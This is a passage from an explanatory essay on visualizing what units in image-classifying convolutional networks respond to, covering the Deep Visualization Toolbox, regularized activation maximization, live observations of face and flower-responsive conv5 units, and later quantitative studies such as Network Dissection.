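
A smaller collection would be quicker to process. Zeiler and Fergus took their top images from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which would take about an hour and a half at the same speed. But a smaller set contains fewer examples of anything unusual, so it is more likely to miss a unit's strongest possible response.

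After the search finds a top image, computing its deconvnet view takes one forward and one backward pass. Optimized images need no search, but each takes many such passes.

### Live views and stored pictures for a user's own network

For each frame, the toolbox subtracts the average ImageNet image, as in training, and runs one forward pass to fill the layer grid and the enlarged map. A backward pass then produces the backward view. Both passes work for any network that runs in Caffe.

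Caffe normally stops the backward calculation before it reaches the pixels, because training adjusts the weights and doesn't need gradients at the input. This leaves the toolbox's backward pane grey. Adding one line to the file that describes the network forces Caffe to continue the calculation to the pixels.

Separate programs compute the stored pictures and save them as image files, and the toolbox loads a unit's pictures when the user selects it. A settings file in the forum thread *Export Weights for Yosinski Deep Vis Toolbox* lists the layers of the supplied network that have such pictures, from conv1 up to the class probabilities. The layers from conv1 to fc8 have 10,568 units in total. Each unit has three sets of nine small pictures, which makes about 285,000 pictures that take up nearly five times as much space as the network itself.

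For any other network, the user has to run these programs. The top images also require a suitable collection of photographs, which someone who has downloaded only the weights may not have. Until the programs have produced the pictures, the user is in much the same position as the visitors to the 2014 demonstration, except that the backward view helps narrow down which part of the scene causes a response.

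The stored pictures are also specific to one set of weights. If the user trains the network further and loads the new weights, the live views show the new behaviour immediately, but the stored pictures still show the old units until someone recomputes them.

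## How were the synthetic images for each unit made?

The nine optimized images in the toolbox's window come from activation maximization, in which a program changes an image step by step to increase one unit's activation. Yosinski and colleagues added constraints to this procedure so that people could recognize something in the images.

### The optimization problem and its first solutions

To the network, an image *x* is a list of 3 × 227 × 227 = 154,587 numbers. Let $a_i(x)$ be the activation of unit *i*, and let $R(x)$ be a penalty that is larger for images that look less natural. The task is to find

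$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a_i(x) - R(x)\big).$$

The program keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the image. Backpropagation computes $\partial a_i/\partial x$, the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image's pixel values, and the program repeatedly moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the activation. The activation can have many local maxima, so this process may end at one that isn't the highest.

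*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method with a fixed limit on the image's overall magnitude. After every step, the program rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training images. Some limit is necessary because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so without a limit the sum has no maximum.

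Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits 28 pixels wide or patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. They started from nine random images per unit, and to their surprise most of them led to roughly the same pattern. With patches 20 pixels wide, different starting images no longer led to the same pattern. They doubted that a simple picture of a high-level unit would exist for much larger images, although they thought convolutional networks might make it possible.

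In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class units in the last layer of a convnet trained on ImageNet. Their penalty was $R(x) = \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values. They maximized a class's score before the softmax, because a program can raise the probability of "gorilla" by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes. When they maximized the probability, the pictures were poor. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, suggest the cause may instead have been a numerical difficulty in optimizing through the softmax.

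Yosinski and colleagues describe the 2013 pictures as only slightly discernible. They wanted better ones, and for the units of every layer.

### Why the unrestrained method gives unrecognizable patterns

The 2019 survey includes an example made without a penalty. The program starts from random noise and maximizes the activation of the "bell pepper" unit in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it still looks like noise.

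This happens because an image has so many numbers to adjust. Suppose that the slopes have an average size of 0.01 and the program changes every number by 1 in the direction that raises the activation, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The change would be invisible, but if the slopes stay about the same over that distance, the activation would rise by 154,587 × 0.01, or about 1,500. Yosinski and colleagues cite work by Ian Goodfellow and others that attributes such images to the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances. A program that only follows the slopes will add up thousands of these tiny gains, which need not produce a picture of a pepper.

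Fleuret gives an analogy in the lecture slides *Optimizing inputs*. Under a simple statistical model of human height, someone three metres tall is more likely to be a man than someone two metres tall. Searching for the height that most strongly indicates a man would therefore produce a height that no man has. The search maximizes how strongly the input indicates the answer but ignores how probable the input is. The penalty *R* is meant to account for that probability.

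### The update and the four regularizers

Yosinski and colleagues write the problem with a penalty but actually use a slightly different procedure. Each step is

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right),$$

where *η* is the step size and $r_\theta$ is an operator that takes an image and returns a slightly more natural version of it. The program climbs a little, tidies the image, and climbs again.

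A penalty can always be turned into an operator of this kind. For $R(x) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x \rVert_2^2$ the gradient is $\lambda x$, so a small descent step of size $\eta$ turns *x* into $(1 - \eta\lambda)x$, which shrinks the image. Operators also allow regularization that can't be written as a penalty. For example, an operator can set the faintest half of the pixels to zero, a sudden jump that isn't a gradient step on any penalty.

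They tried four operators, each aimed at a different fault.

**L2 decay** multiplies every value by $1 - \theta_{\text{decay}}$. It reduces extreme pixel values, which are rare in photographs and can dominate the picture even when only a few pixels have them. If the slope adds the same amount *p* to a value at every step, the value stops growing at $p(1-\theta_{\text{decay}})/\theta_{\text{decay}}$. With a decay of 0.3, that limit is 2.3*p*. With a decay of 0.0001, it is 9,999*p*, so it hardly matters in a run of ordinary length.

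**Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This weakens high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a few pixels. A blur of width *σ* multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every *T* pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}$. At *σ* = 1, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next keeps less than 1% of its strength, while one that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95%.

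Blurring takes more computing than the other operators, so the program can do it only every few steps. This loses little, because one wider blur can replace several narrow ones. Raising the factor for width 1 to the fourth power gives $e^{-2\pi^2 \cdot 4/T^2}$, which is the factor for width 2. The squares of the widths add, so four blurs of width 1 equal one blur of width 2. This remains roughly true if the image changes a little between blurs.

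**Clipping pixels of small norm** removes faint patterns that remain after decay and blurring. These patterns appear all over the image because almost every pixel has a nonzero gradient, so changing it can raise the activation slightly. The operator computes each pixel's norm, $\sqrt{r^2 + g^2 + b^2}$ over its three colour values, and sets pixels with norms below a chosen percentile to zero. The average ImageNet image is subtracted from the network's inputs, so a pixel set to zero matches the average.

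**Clipping pixels of small contribution** has the same purpose but removes the pixels that matter least to the unit, however bright they are. The exact contribution of pixel *j* is $|a_i(x) - a_i(x_{-j})|$, where $x_{-j}$ is the image with that pixel set to zero. Computing it takes one forward pass for each of the 51,529 pixels. At nine images a second, the speed of the search for top images, that would take more than an hour and a half per step. The program instead assumes that the activation changes in a straight line as the pixel goes to zero, which gives

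$$|a_i(x) - a_i(x_{-j})| \approx \Big|\sum_{c} x_{j,c}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_{j,c}}\Big|,$$

with *c* running over the three colours. One backward pass supplies the slopes for all pixels at once. Here are two made-up pixels on which the two clipping rules disagree:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 10, −4, 2 | 60, 50, 40 |
| Slopes | 0.3, 0.5, −0.2 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 |
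| Norm | 11 | 88 |
| Estimated contribution | 0.6 | 0.15 |

If only one of the two pixels can stay, clipping by norm removes A and clipping by contribution removes B. Because the formula uses an absolute value, the operator also keeps pixels that strongly lower the activation. Yosinski and colleagues leave those pixels to the ascent step, because setting them to zero could be too large a change for the linear estimate to be reliable.

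### The 300 settings and the four that survived

Each operator helps when used alone, but too much of any one can spoil the result. Strong decay stops the optimization from working at all, and heavy clipping makes the pictures harder to read. To find good combinations, Yosinski and colleagues drew 300 settings at random, looked at the pictures, and kept four settings that complemented each other:

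| Setting | L2 decay | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Norm percentile clipped | Contribution percentile clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

For the gorilla class, setting 1 gives a few separate regions, setting 2 gives fine, high-frequency detail, and setting 3 gives smoother shapes. The researchers considered setting 3 the best single choice but recommended looking at all four styles together.

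Each setting uses exactly two of the four operators, and only one setting uses clipping by contribution, the most elaborate of the four. Setting 3 produced most of the paper's pictures of other classes and all of its pictures of hidden units, including a montage with one picture for each of the 1,376 convolutional units. That setting uses neither kind of clipping, and its decay of 0.0001 would reduce a pixel value by only about 10% over 1,000 steps. The look of the best-known pictures therefore comes mainly from blurring the image every fourth step.

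Blurring also softens real edges. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call the 2015 images overly blurry and switch to total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels that removes noise but keeps edges sharp. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already used it to reconstruct images from whole layers. However, blurring worked equally well if the program gradually reduced the blur width and randomly shifted the image between steps.

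### Why high frequencies dominate

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain the fine patterns that make blurring necessary, starting from a measurement in conv1, whose units include edge filters for coarse and fine patterns. Across the ImageNet validation images and four separately trained networks, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, while the five highest-frequency ones averaged 5.4, about 17 times lower. This is probably because photographs contain much more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones.

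Suppose a conv2 unit uses both coarse and fine filters. A coarse filter with an activation of 90 needs a weight of 0.1 to contribute 9 to the unit's sum. A fine filter with an activation of 5.4 needs a weight of 1.67 to contribute the same amount. The backward pass multiplies the signal to each filter by that filter's weight, so the fine filter receives a signal about 17 times as strong. Following the slopes then changes fine patterns in the image far more than coarse ones.

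The measured activations fit this account, but its central step, that the weights from fine filters may have to be larger, is an assumption. Yosinski and colleagues argue for it but report no measurements of those weights. They also assume that a unit's average activation represents its whole range, which they say held for most units they looked at. They ask for more study before drawing a firm conclusion.

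*Feature Visualization* (2017) points to a different cause: pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time leave a checkerboard pattern in the slopes. With max-pooling, each window passes its signal back to a single position, which creates abrupt differences between neighbouring positions. Experiments in *Saliency strikes back* (2023) support this explanation. In ResNets, a later family of convnets, the high-frequency content of the slopes jumped at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it.

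That is stronger evidence than the 2015 measurement because the experimenters changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change. The earlier explanation, which concerns the weights between the first two layers of AlexNet, could also be true of the same network.

### What the pictures are evidence of

Yosinski and colleagues chose the settings by looking for recognizable pictures, then chose which pictures to print. For most classes they selected four interpretable images, and they say in the caption to the main display of hidden units that they picked the examples by hand for diversity and interpretability. They also published the unselected montage and nine images for every unit online, so anyone could check how typical the examples were.

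Choosing settings by how the pictures looked affects some conclusions more than others. A blur and a slight decay contain no information about gorillas, so if a gorilla's face appears in the picture for the gorilla unit, its shape must come from the network. Trying 300 settings could hardly produce one by luck. But the pictures cannot be used to estimate what fraction of units detect something people can name, because the settings were tuned until the pictures looked like nameable things. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) treats regularization as an interpretation made before anyone looks at the result.

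There is also little reason to think a recognizable picture answers the original problem better. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) tuned a later version of the method in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable the image was.

Yosinski and colleagues write that in nearly every case one can guess the class from a set of its pictures. This is their impression, formed when they already knew the answers, and it covers only the last layer, where every unit has a label to check a guess against. Hidden units have no labels, so it would take experiments with human subjects to find out whether the pictures help other people work out what those units do.

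Even a perfectly clear picture has two further problems. The first is that the objective rewards high activation in one unit without penalizing it in others. Hartebeests and impalas are similar-looking antelopes, so an image made for the hartebeest unit will probably also activate the impala unit, and may not show what is special to either. Erhan and colleagues had fed each optimized pattern to all the units of a layer in their small networks and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units, but the 2015 paper reports no such test.

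The second is variety. Yosinski and colleagues hoped that starting from different random images would reveal the range of things that activate a unit. According to the 2019 survey, random starts often end in similar pictures, as they had for Erhan and colleagues, so nine similar pictures are weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. Starting from something more structured than noise can make a large difference, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image.

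### Do classifiers know what a whole animal looks like?

The pictures also led Yosinski and colleagues to a claim about what classifiers learn. A common explanation for fooling images was that a classifier learns only what separates one class from another. For example, it could recognize a jaguar by its spots and ignore its four legs. On this view, it should be impossible to use a classifier to synthesize a convincing image of a jaguar.

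Some of the 2015 pictures, however, show beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. A blur of width 1 relates a pixel only to its near neighbours, so it can't have arranged the parts of a beetle. Yosinski and colleagues infer that the network's weights hold "generative" structure, meaning information about how whole objects look as well as what distinguishes them. They suggest that earlier pictures didn't show this structure because the constraints on the image were too weak.

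The reasoning about where the structure comes from is sound, but a few selected images of beetles don't show how common such structure is. Many images made this way contain scattered pieces, such as several patches of shiny pepper skin instead of one pepper. Nguyen and colleagues leave open in their 2019 survey whether the scattering comes from the network or the method. A program that adjusts pixels separately can raise the activation more easily by adding another patch of skin than by arranging the existing patches into a pepper.

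### Learned image priors

The restraints in the 2015 paper are simple image priors, rules that make some images more probable than others regardless of how the unit responds to them. L2 decay, for example, amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image. Later researchers replaced such rules with information from real photographs.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* produced different images for the same unit by varying the starting point of the optimization. For each class, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the photographs into ten clusters of similar images, averaged 15 photographs from each cluster, and started the optimization from each blurry average. For the bell pepper unit, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, with more natural colours. Hidden units in the fully connected layers behaved differently. One fc6 unit responded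 to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, human faces and trucks, but the optimization produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from an average of faces or of cars.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs* uses a second network, the generator, which first learns to turn a code of 4,096 numbers, taken from fc6, back into a realistic photograph. The program then adjusts the code, rather than the pixels, until the generator's output strongly activates the chosen unit. Each step changes the whole image in a coordinated way, and the results look far more like photographs than the 2015 pictures do.

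The prior is so strong that the realism might come from the generator and reveal little about the unit. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 normal classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. One classifier's altered photographs had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The same generator produced coherent objects for the normal classes, and shuffled, miscoloured or blurred ones for the altered classes. This is good evidence that the pictures reflect what a unit has learned, and it supports the 2015 claim about whole objects better than the beetles do.

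The generator still affects how the images look. It renders the faces of people and animals badly, so when people use the method to check for face detectors, a missing face might reflect the generator's limits rather than the unit's preferences. The images are also worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which differ more from the network whose codes the generator learned to invert. *Feature Visualization* describes a general trade-off in which stronger priors give more realistic images but make it harder to tell which parts come from the unit.

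The method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) controls high frequencies without a learned prior. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The program keeps the strengths fixed and adjusts only the positions, so fine patterns cannot grow to dominate the image. This made clear images possible for much larger networks than AlexNet. The basic step has changed little since 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses plain gradient ascent.

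## What did researchers report after watching units live?

In a few paragraphs of their 2015 paper, Yosinski and colleagues list what they noticed while using the toolbox. They describe three conv5 units by number, name several other detectors, and report that some layers are much steadier than others. They made all these observations by eye and give no error rates.

### Unit 151 and faces

The most detailed observation is of unit 151 in conv5 (conv5_151). It responded to people's faces in front of the webcam, to a cat's face, and to the faces in a photograph of lions. It kept responding when the scale, pose, lighting and context changed. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the unit detects human and animal faces.

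Anyone with the toolbox can repeat the test by leaning back, turning their head, switching off a lamp or moving to another room. Each change weakens a rival explanation. A unit that depended on the wall behind the user should stop responding in a different room. The lions and the cat are especially helpful because their fur rules out skin colour as the only explanation.

However, all of these trials used a face. A unit that responds to any two dark spots above a third would give the same results in most of them. To rule that out, the user would have to hold up objects that only resemble a face, such as an electrical socket. Yosinski and colleagues describe no such trials.

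Suppose, for example, that a unit responds to 90% of photographs with a face and 10% of those without. People at a webcam nearly always have their own face in view, so the unit would seem to detect faces almost every time. But in a collection where one photograph in six contains a face, more than a third of the photographs that activate the unit would contain no face.

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* quotes Yosinski in a recorded demonstration, cautiously remarking that the neuron "seems to respond to faces". He also predicts that darker eyes and rosier lips would make it respond even more strongly, which a user could test with make-up. In the same article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects that such interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder". Her objection is to the label "face", which is the viewer's interpretation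 of what made the activation map light up, and not to the activation itself, which anyone can see.

The cat's face also strongly activated a second unit, conv5_111. That unit's top nine images are all cats, and its optimized images show catlike fur and ears, which matches its live response. The live response of conv5_151 matches its stored images less well, because its top nine are all human faces. Someone who had seen only those nine would have called it a human-face detector. Since the cat activates both units, it takes a human face to show that conv5_151 isn't just another cat unit.

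### Text, fruit, shoulders and wheels

Here are the reported detectors together:

| Unit | What was in view | What it responded to | Top nine images |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_151 | people, a cat, lions | human and animal faces | human faces |
| conv5_111 | a cat | the cat's face | cats |
| conv5_2 | a cat on a flowered blanket | the flowers | dog faces |
| conv5 units without numbers | people and objects moving in front of the camera | shoulders, text | not given |
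| conv4 and conv5 units without numbers | not specified | flowers, fruit | not given |
| later convolutional units without numbers | not specified | wheels | not given |

The evidence for the last three rows is weaker. They don't include unit numbers, so a reader can't go straight to the units and check them. Yosinski and colleagues also write that one can find such detectors from the live view or the optimized images, preferably both, so it isn't clear which ones they first noticed live.

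The researchers were surprised that so many units matched things people can name, and they concluded that the representations on conv4 and conv5 are "surprisingly local". In their discussion, they more cautiously call the later convolutional layers "somewhat local" and note that some units match no natural part of an object, so the network may divide up the world differently from people.

Finding a unit that responds to text doesn't establish that the network represents text locally, because many other units might also carry information about it. Viewers are more likely to notice and remember the units they can name. Yosinski and colleagues don't report how many of the 256 conv5 units they could name.

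Based on this observation, the researchers suggest that when training a new model on top of conv4 or conv5, it may help to encourage each new unit to use only a few of the existing ones, since a few might be enough to build an important higher-level feature. They don't report testing this idea.

### Why would a network without a face label detect faces?

The network was trained on labels for 1,000 classes, none of them called "face" or "text". Yosinski and colleagues say it developed detectors for both because faces and text provide useful partial information. A face makes some classes more likely than others, even though it doesn't settle which class a photograph belongs to. The researchers compare this with Zhou and colleagues' finding that convnets trained only to label scenes develop detectors for objects such as chairs and sofas.

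This explanation requires faces to be common in the training photographs and more common in some classes than in others. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector on 1,431,093 images from the ImageNet contest and paid crowdworkers to correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images (17% of the total), although only three of the 1,000 classes (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) are people.

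The faces are also very unevenly spread:

| Group of classes | Images with a human face |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 35.3% |
| All classes | 17.0% |
| Insects | 1.8% |
| Birds | 1.7% |

Clothing classes make up 4.4% of all images but 15% of images with faces, so an image with a face is about 3.5 times as likely as images overall to belong to a clothing class. It is about a tenth as likely to belong to a bird class. A unit that detects faces would therefore help later layers narrow down the answer, as the explanation requires.

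The number of images with faces depends on the counting method. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports a lower, fully automatic count from a different detector, which found people's faces in 83,436 training and validation images, or about 6%. The count by Yang and colleagues is probably closer because people corrected it. In 20 classes chosen to be difficult, the corrected results still averaged about one missed face and one false alarm per 50 images. Before correction, Amazon's detector had produced 32 false alarms in 50 gorilla photographs, so it responded to animal faces as well as human ones, as conv5_151 does.

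The network may not rely on faces even if they are informative. Yang and colleagues also trained AlexNet on images with every face blurred and tested it on similarly blurred images. The share of images with the right class among its five best guesses fell only from 78.8% to 78.6%. Averaged over all the networks they tried, accuracy fell much more for a few classes whose objects overlap with faces, including harmonica (8.9 percentage points), mask (8.7) and snorkel (6.0).

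Faces may matter more than the tiny overall loss suggests, because a blurred head on a pair of shoulders still shows that a person is present, and a network trained on such pictures can learn to use the blur as a clue. The larger losses are ambiguous too, because blurring a face also blurs the mask on it.

Removing the photographs altogether is a more direct test. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed images from ImageNet that showed faces of humans or other primates, cartoons, or face-like artwork. They trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images. They then looked for conv5 units that responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object, and found two, compared with four in a normal AlexNet. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two.

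These units were much less selective. In the normal network, a face unit's average activation for faces was 3.63 times its activation for the next-best category, but in the network trained without faces it was only 1.29 times. This supports part of the 2015 explanation, because having faces in the training set seems to turn a slight preference into a strong one. The comparison is imperfect because the network trained without faces also had about half as many training images and only 736 classes. The screening criteria also allowed dogs and cats, whose faces may have supplied some of the same features.

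A unit may respond slightly more to one kind of picture even without training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 positions in conv5 responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. Such positions became less selective after training on a version of ImageNet with few faces, and more selective after training on ImageNet with extra face pictures.

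Training on ordinary ImageNet also made face-selective units less selective than those in the random network. This seems to conflict with the strong face units that Xu and colleagues found after ordinary training, but the two groups measured selectivity differently. Baek and colleagues treat each position in a map separately and average over every position that passes their test, while Xu and colleagues examine the few whole units that respond best to faces. Usefulness for classification is therefore a plausible reason why conv5_151 responds so clearly to faces, but it is not needed to explain why a unit prefers faces at all. Showing that training produced a face unit requires comparing it with the units of an untrained network.

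### The unit for dog faces and flowers

Unit conv5_2, whose top images are the dog faces, is the clearest case of live input showing something the top images did not. In the scene with the cat, its activation map lit up at the bottom of the picture and halfway up the right side, where the blanket had flowers on it.

The layout of the map was essential here, because if the toolbox had displayed only the unit's highest activation, a user might have attributed it to the cat.

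A unit's top nine images out of 1.3 million can easily miss a weaker response. Suppose that dog faces raise the unit's activation to as much as 100 and flowers to no more than 60. If 10,000 training photographs contain dog faces that score above 60, the first flower ranks 10,001st at best, so even the top 100 images wouldn't include one. A live camera feeds the network whatever is in the room, regardless of where it would rank, so the user can discover the response to flowers without suspecting it beforehand.

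Yosinski and colleagues reported that the optimized images showed the flowers in part. This makes it less likely that the response was peculiar to one blanket, although people may more easily see flowers in a synthetic image once they know to look for them.

Researchers now call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and conv5_2 is an early example. However, the unit might respond to any dark centre surrounded by lighter shapes, an arrangement that both dog faces and flowers can have. A user could test this by holding up real flowers, a polka-dot cloth and a photograph of a dog with its nose covered. The paper reports only one blanket and no activation values, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

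Conv5_151 also responded more broadly than its top images suggested, but the user only has to widen the label to include a lion's face. No single everyday word covers both things that conv5_2 responds to.

### Camera noise and the last layers

Yosinski and colleagues also compared how steady the layers were. When they loaded photographs from Flickr or Google Images, the network often gave the correct class a probability near one. A typical webcam view, such as a person in a room, contained none of the network's 1,000 classes, so no class got a high probability, as they expected.

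The low probabilities varied considerably in response to tiny changes, often just webcam noise, although the researchers had also expected them to stay constant while the scene did. The fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 were similarly sensitive. Much of the computation in the lower layers was more robust, and in conv5 the detectors for faces, shoulders and text kept responding as people and objects moved. A few months earlier, Parag Mital had seen labels jump between categories in a still scene with ofxCaffe.

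The softmax function accounts for some of the difference in the class probabilities. Suppose that noise raises one class's score by 0.5 while the other scores stay the same. A probability of 0.99 would rise to 0.994, a change too small to notice on the screen, while a probability of 0.20 would rise to 0.29, perhaps enough to overtake another class.

This explanation can't account for fc6 and fc7, which come before the softmax. One possible reason is that each fc6 unit sums 9,216 inputs from across the image, so noise anywhere can affect it, while a conv5 activation depends on a smaller region. Yosinski and colleagues don't offer a cause.

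Their photographs also differ from the webcam views in two ways, since a stored photograph contains a trained class and has no flicker. Without flicker, the network's output can't fluctuate. A better test would be to put a trained object, such as a computer keyboard, in front of the webcam and check whether the probabilities stabilize. The cat scene was close to this test, since the network's top two predictions were "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard", but a screenshot can't show whether they were stable.

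The optimized images give a different impression of the same layers. The images for a single unit become much more varied between conv5 and fc6, which Yosinski and colleagues take as a sign that higher units tolerate more variation in what they detect. The two findings are compatible because a unit can respond strongly to many different views of an object and still fluctuate when nothing it was trained to recognize is in view. The live display was better suited to revealing the fluctuation, since optimized images show only what activates a unit strongly.

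### Fifty dog units in another network

Audun Øygard separately surveyed the last of the five convolutional layers in the network VGG-S and published the survey on his own site as *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016). He made an optimized image for each of the layer's 512 units, gradually reducing the blur as the image took shape, and looked through the results without using a camera.

Øygard counted "somewhere around 50" units with dog-related features, or about 10% of the layer, but found only one that clearly detected cat features. The number of dog units surprised him. The layer may have so many because ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, including similar ones such as the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky, and a network needs detailed dog features to tell them apart.

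The count is one person's rough tally, without a rule for what makes a unit dog-related. Øygard suggests that a tenth of the network may be "dedicated solely to dogs", but an optimized image shows only something that strongly activates a unit, so it can't establish that the unit responds to nothing else. Conv5_2 would presumably have been counted as a dog unit too if nobody had noticed the flowers.

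Some of Øygard's other findings match the 2015 list. He saw units that seemed to detect shoulders, collars, brass instruments, pitched roofs and bottle tops. When he couldn't interpret a unit's optimized image, the images that activated it most sometimes helped. One such unit turned out to respond to out-of-focus backgrounds, which are hard to recognize in a synthetic picture.

The reports disagree most about faces. In *Peeking inside Convnets*, the face above a collar looks like a flesh-coloured blob, and Øygard concluded that the network didn't seem to have learned faces in detail. He suggested that the network might not have needed the details or had room for them, or that the method might have failed to draw them. A live test could help separate these explanations. If a VGG-S unit responded to a face in front of a webcam and stopped when the user covered the eyes, the method would have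 failed to draw details the network had learned.

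## Do single units really detect faces, text and objects?

Reports from live toolboxes that single units detect faces, text or objects are based on what a few people noticed on a screen. Checking them requires defining what counts as a detector and applying that definition to many units and images. Several groups have done this since 2014, and the number of detectors they find depends heavily on the definition.

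### Naming what the strongest images share

In a 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and the other on the 205 scene categories of Places, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at the 60 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a part, an object or a scene. To catch careless answers, the study also required each worker to reject three images that clearly didn't belong.

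A unit's precision is the share of its 60 images that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. These include units with themes such as "blue" and "vertical lines", so not all of them detect objects. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 that responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps.

The scene network had more units that detected objects than the network trained on objects, although it was trained without object labels. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units for an object correlated strongly (0.84) with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best clue, and less strongly (0.54) with how common the object was. This supports Yosinski and colleagues' suggestion that a network develops detectors for things that help with its task. The object network's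 units fit the same pattern, since fifteen of them detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, much as Øygard later found in VGG-S.

The unit conv5_2, which responded to both dog faces and flowers, could easily be mistaken for a dog detector because the method uses only top images. The workers also chose the theme after seeing the images, so a unit passed if they could name anything its top images had in common.

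### Comparing activation maps with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a fixed list of concepts. They assembled Broden, a collection of photographs labelled for 1,197 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

For each unit, the program finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the region *M* above that level. It then compares *M* with the region *L* that carries a given label, adding up over all the images:

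$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

This score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. It is 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and label it with the best-scoring concept.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit's region and the labelled heads each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77/(2,000 − 77) = 0.04. The unit's other 923 pixels can lie anywhere. The threshold is still far above chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score only about 0.0025.

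The maximum possible score is also low for common concepts. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels and the unit's region covers 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. A unit with a modest score may therefore be quite accurate in the places where it responds most strongly. Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

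Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give these counts for whole objects in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Trained on | Units that detect objects | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 of 256 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 of 256 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

The scene-trained AlexNet again has more object units than the object-trained one, but its total of 81 is well below the 141 in the earlier study. Part of the difference comes from Broden's fixed set of labels. A unit that responds to something outside that set scores badly, however consistent it is.

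Human raters also checked the labels for a scene-trained AlexNet. They accepted a person's description for 194 of the 256 conv5 units, 114 of which responded to objects. For those 194 units, a second group of raters approved 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic ones. Some disagreements are as much about wording as about the unit. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, for example, people called one conv4 unit a detector of horizontal lines, while the program called it a crosswalk detector.

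The closest label to "face" in the published results is "head". On the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues list unit 138 in conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet as a head detector. A unit-by-unit report from MIT CSAIL on another conv5 layer gives a head unit a score of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for a wheel unit. A second MIT CSAIL report found two head units and a hair unit in a network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame, without any image labels. Those three units scored only 0.04 to 0.06, just above the threshold, and a head unit need not respond specifically to faces. Still, these results were measured on labelled pixels, and they agree with the 2015 claim that such units can develop without face labels.

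### Rotating the axes of a layer

*Network Dissection* also provided a way to revisit the dispute over local and distributed representations. Szegedy and colleagues had concluded that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, replacing all the units of a layer with such mixtures should leave the number of detectors about the same.

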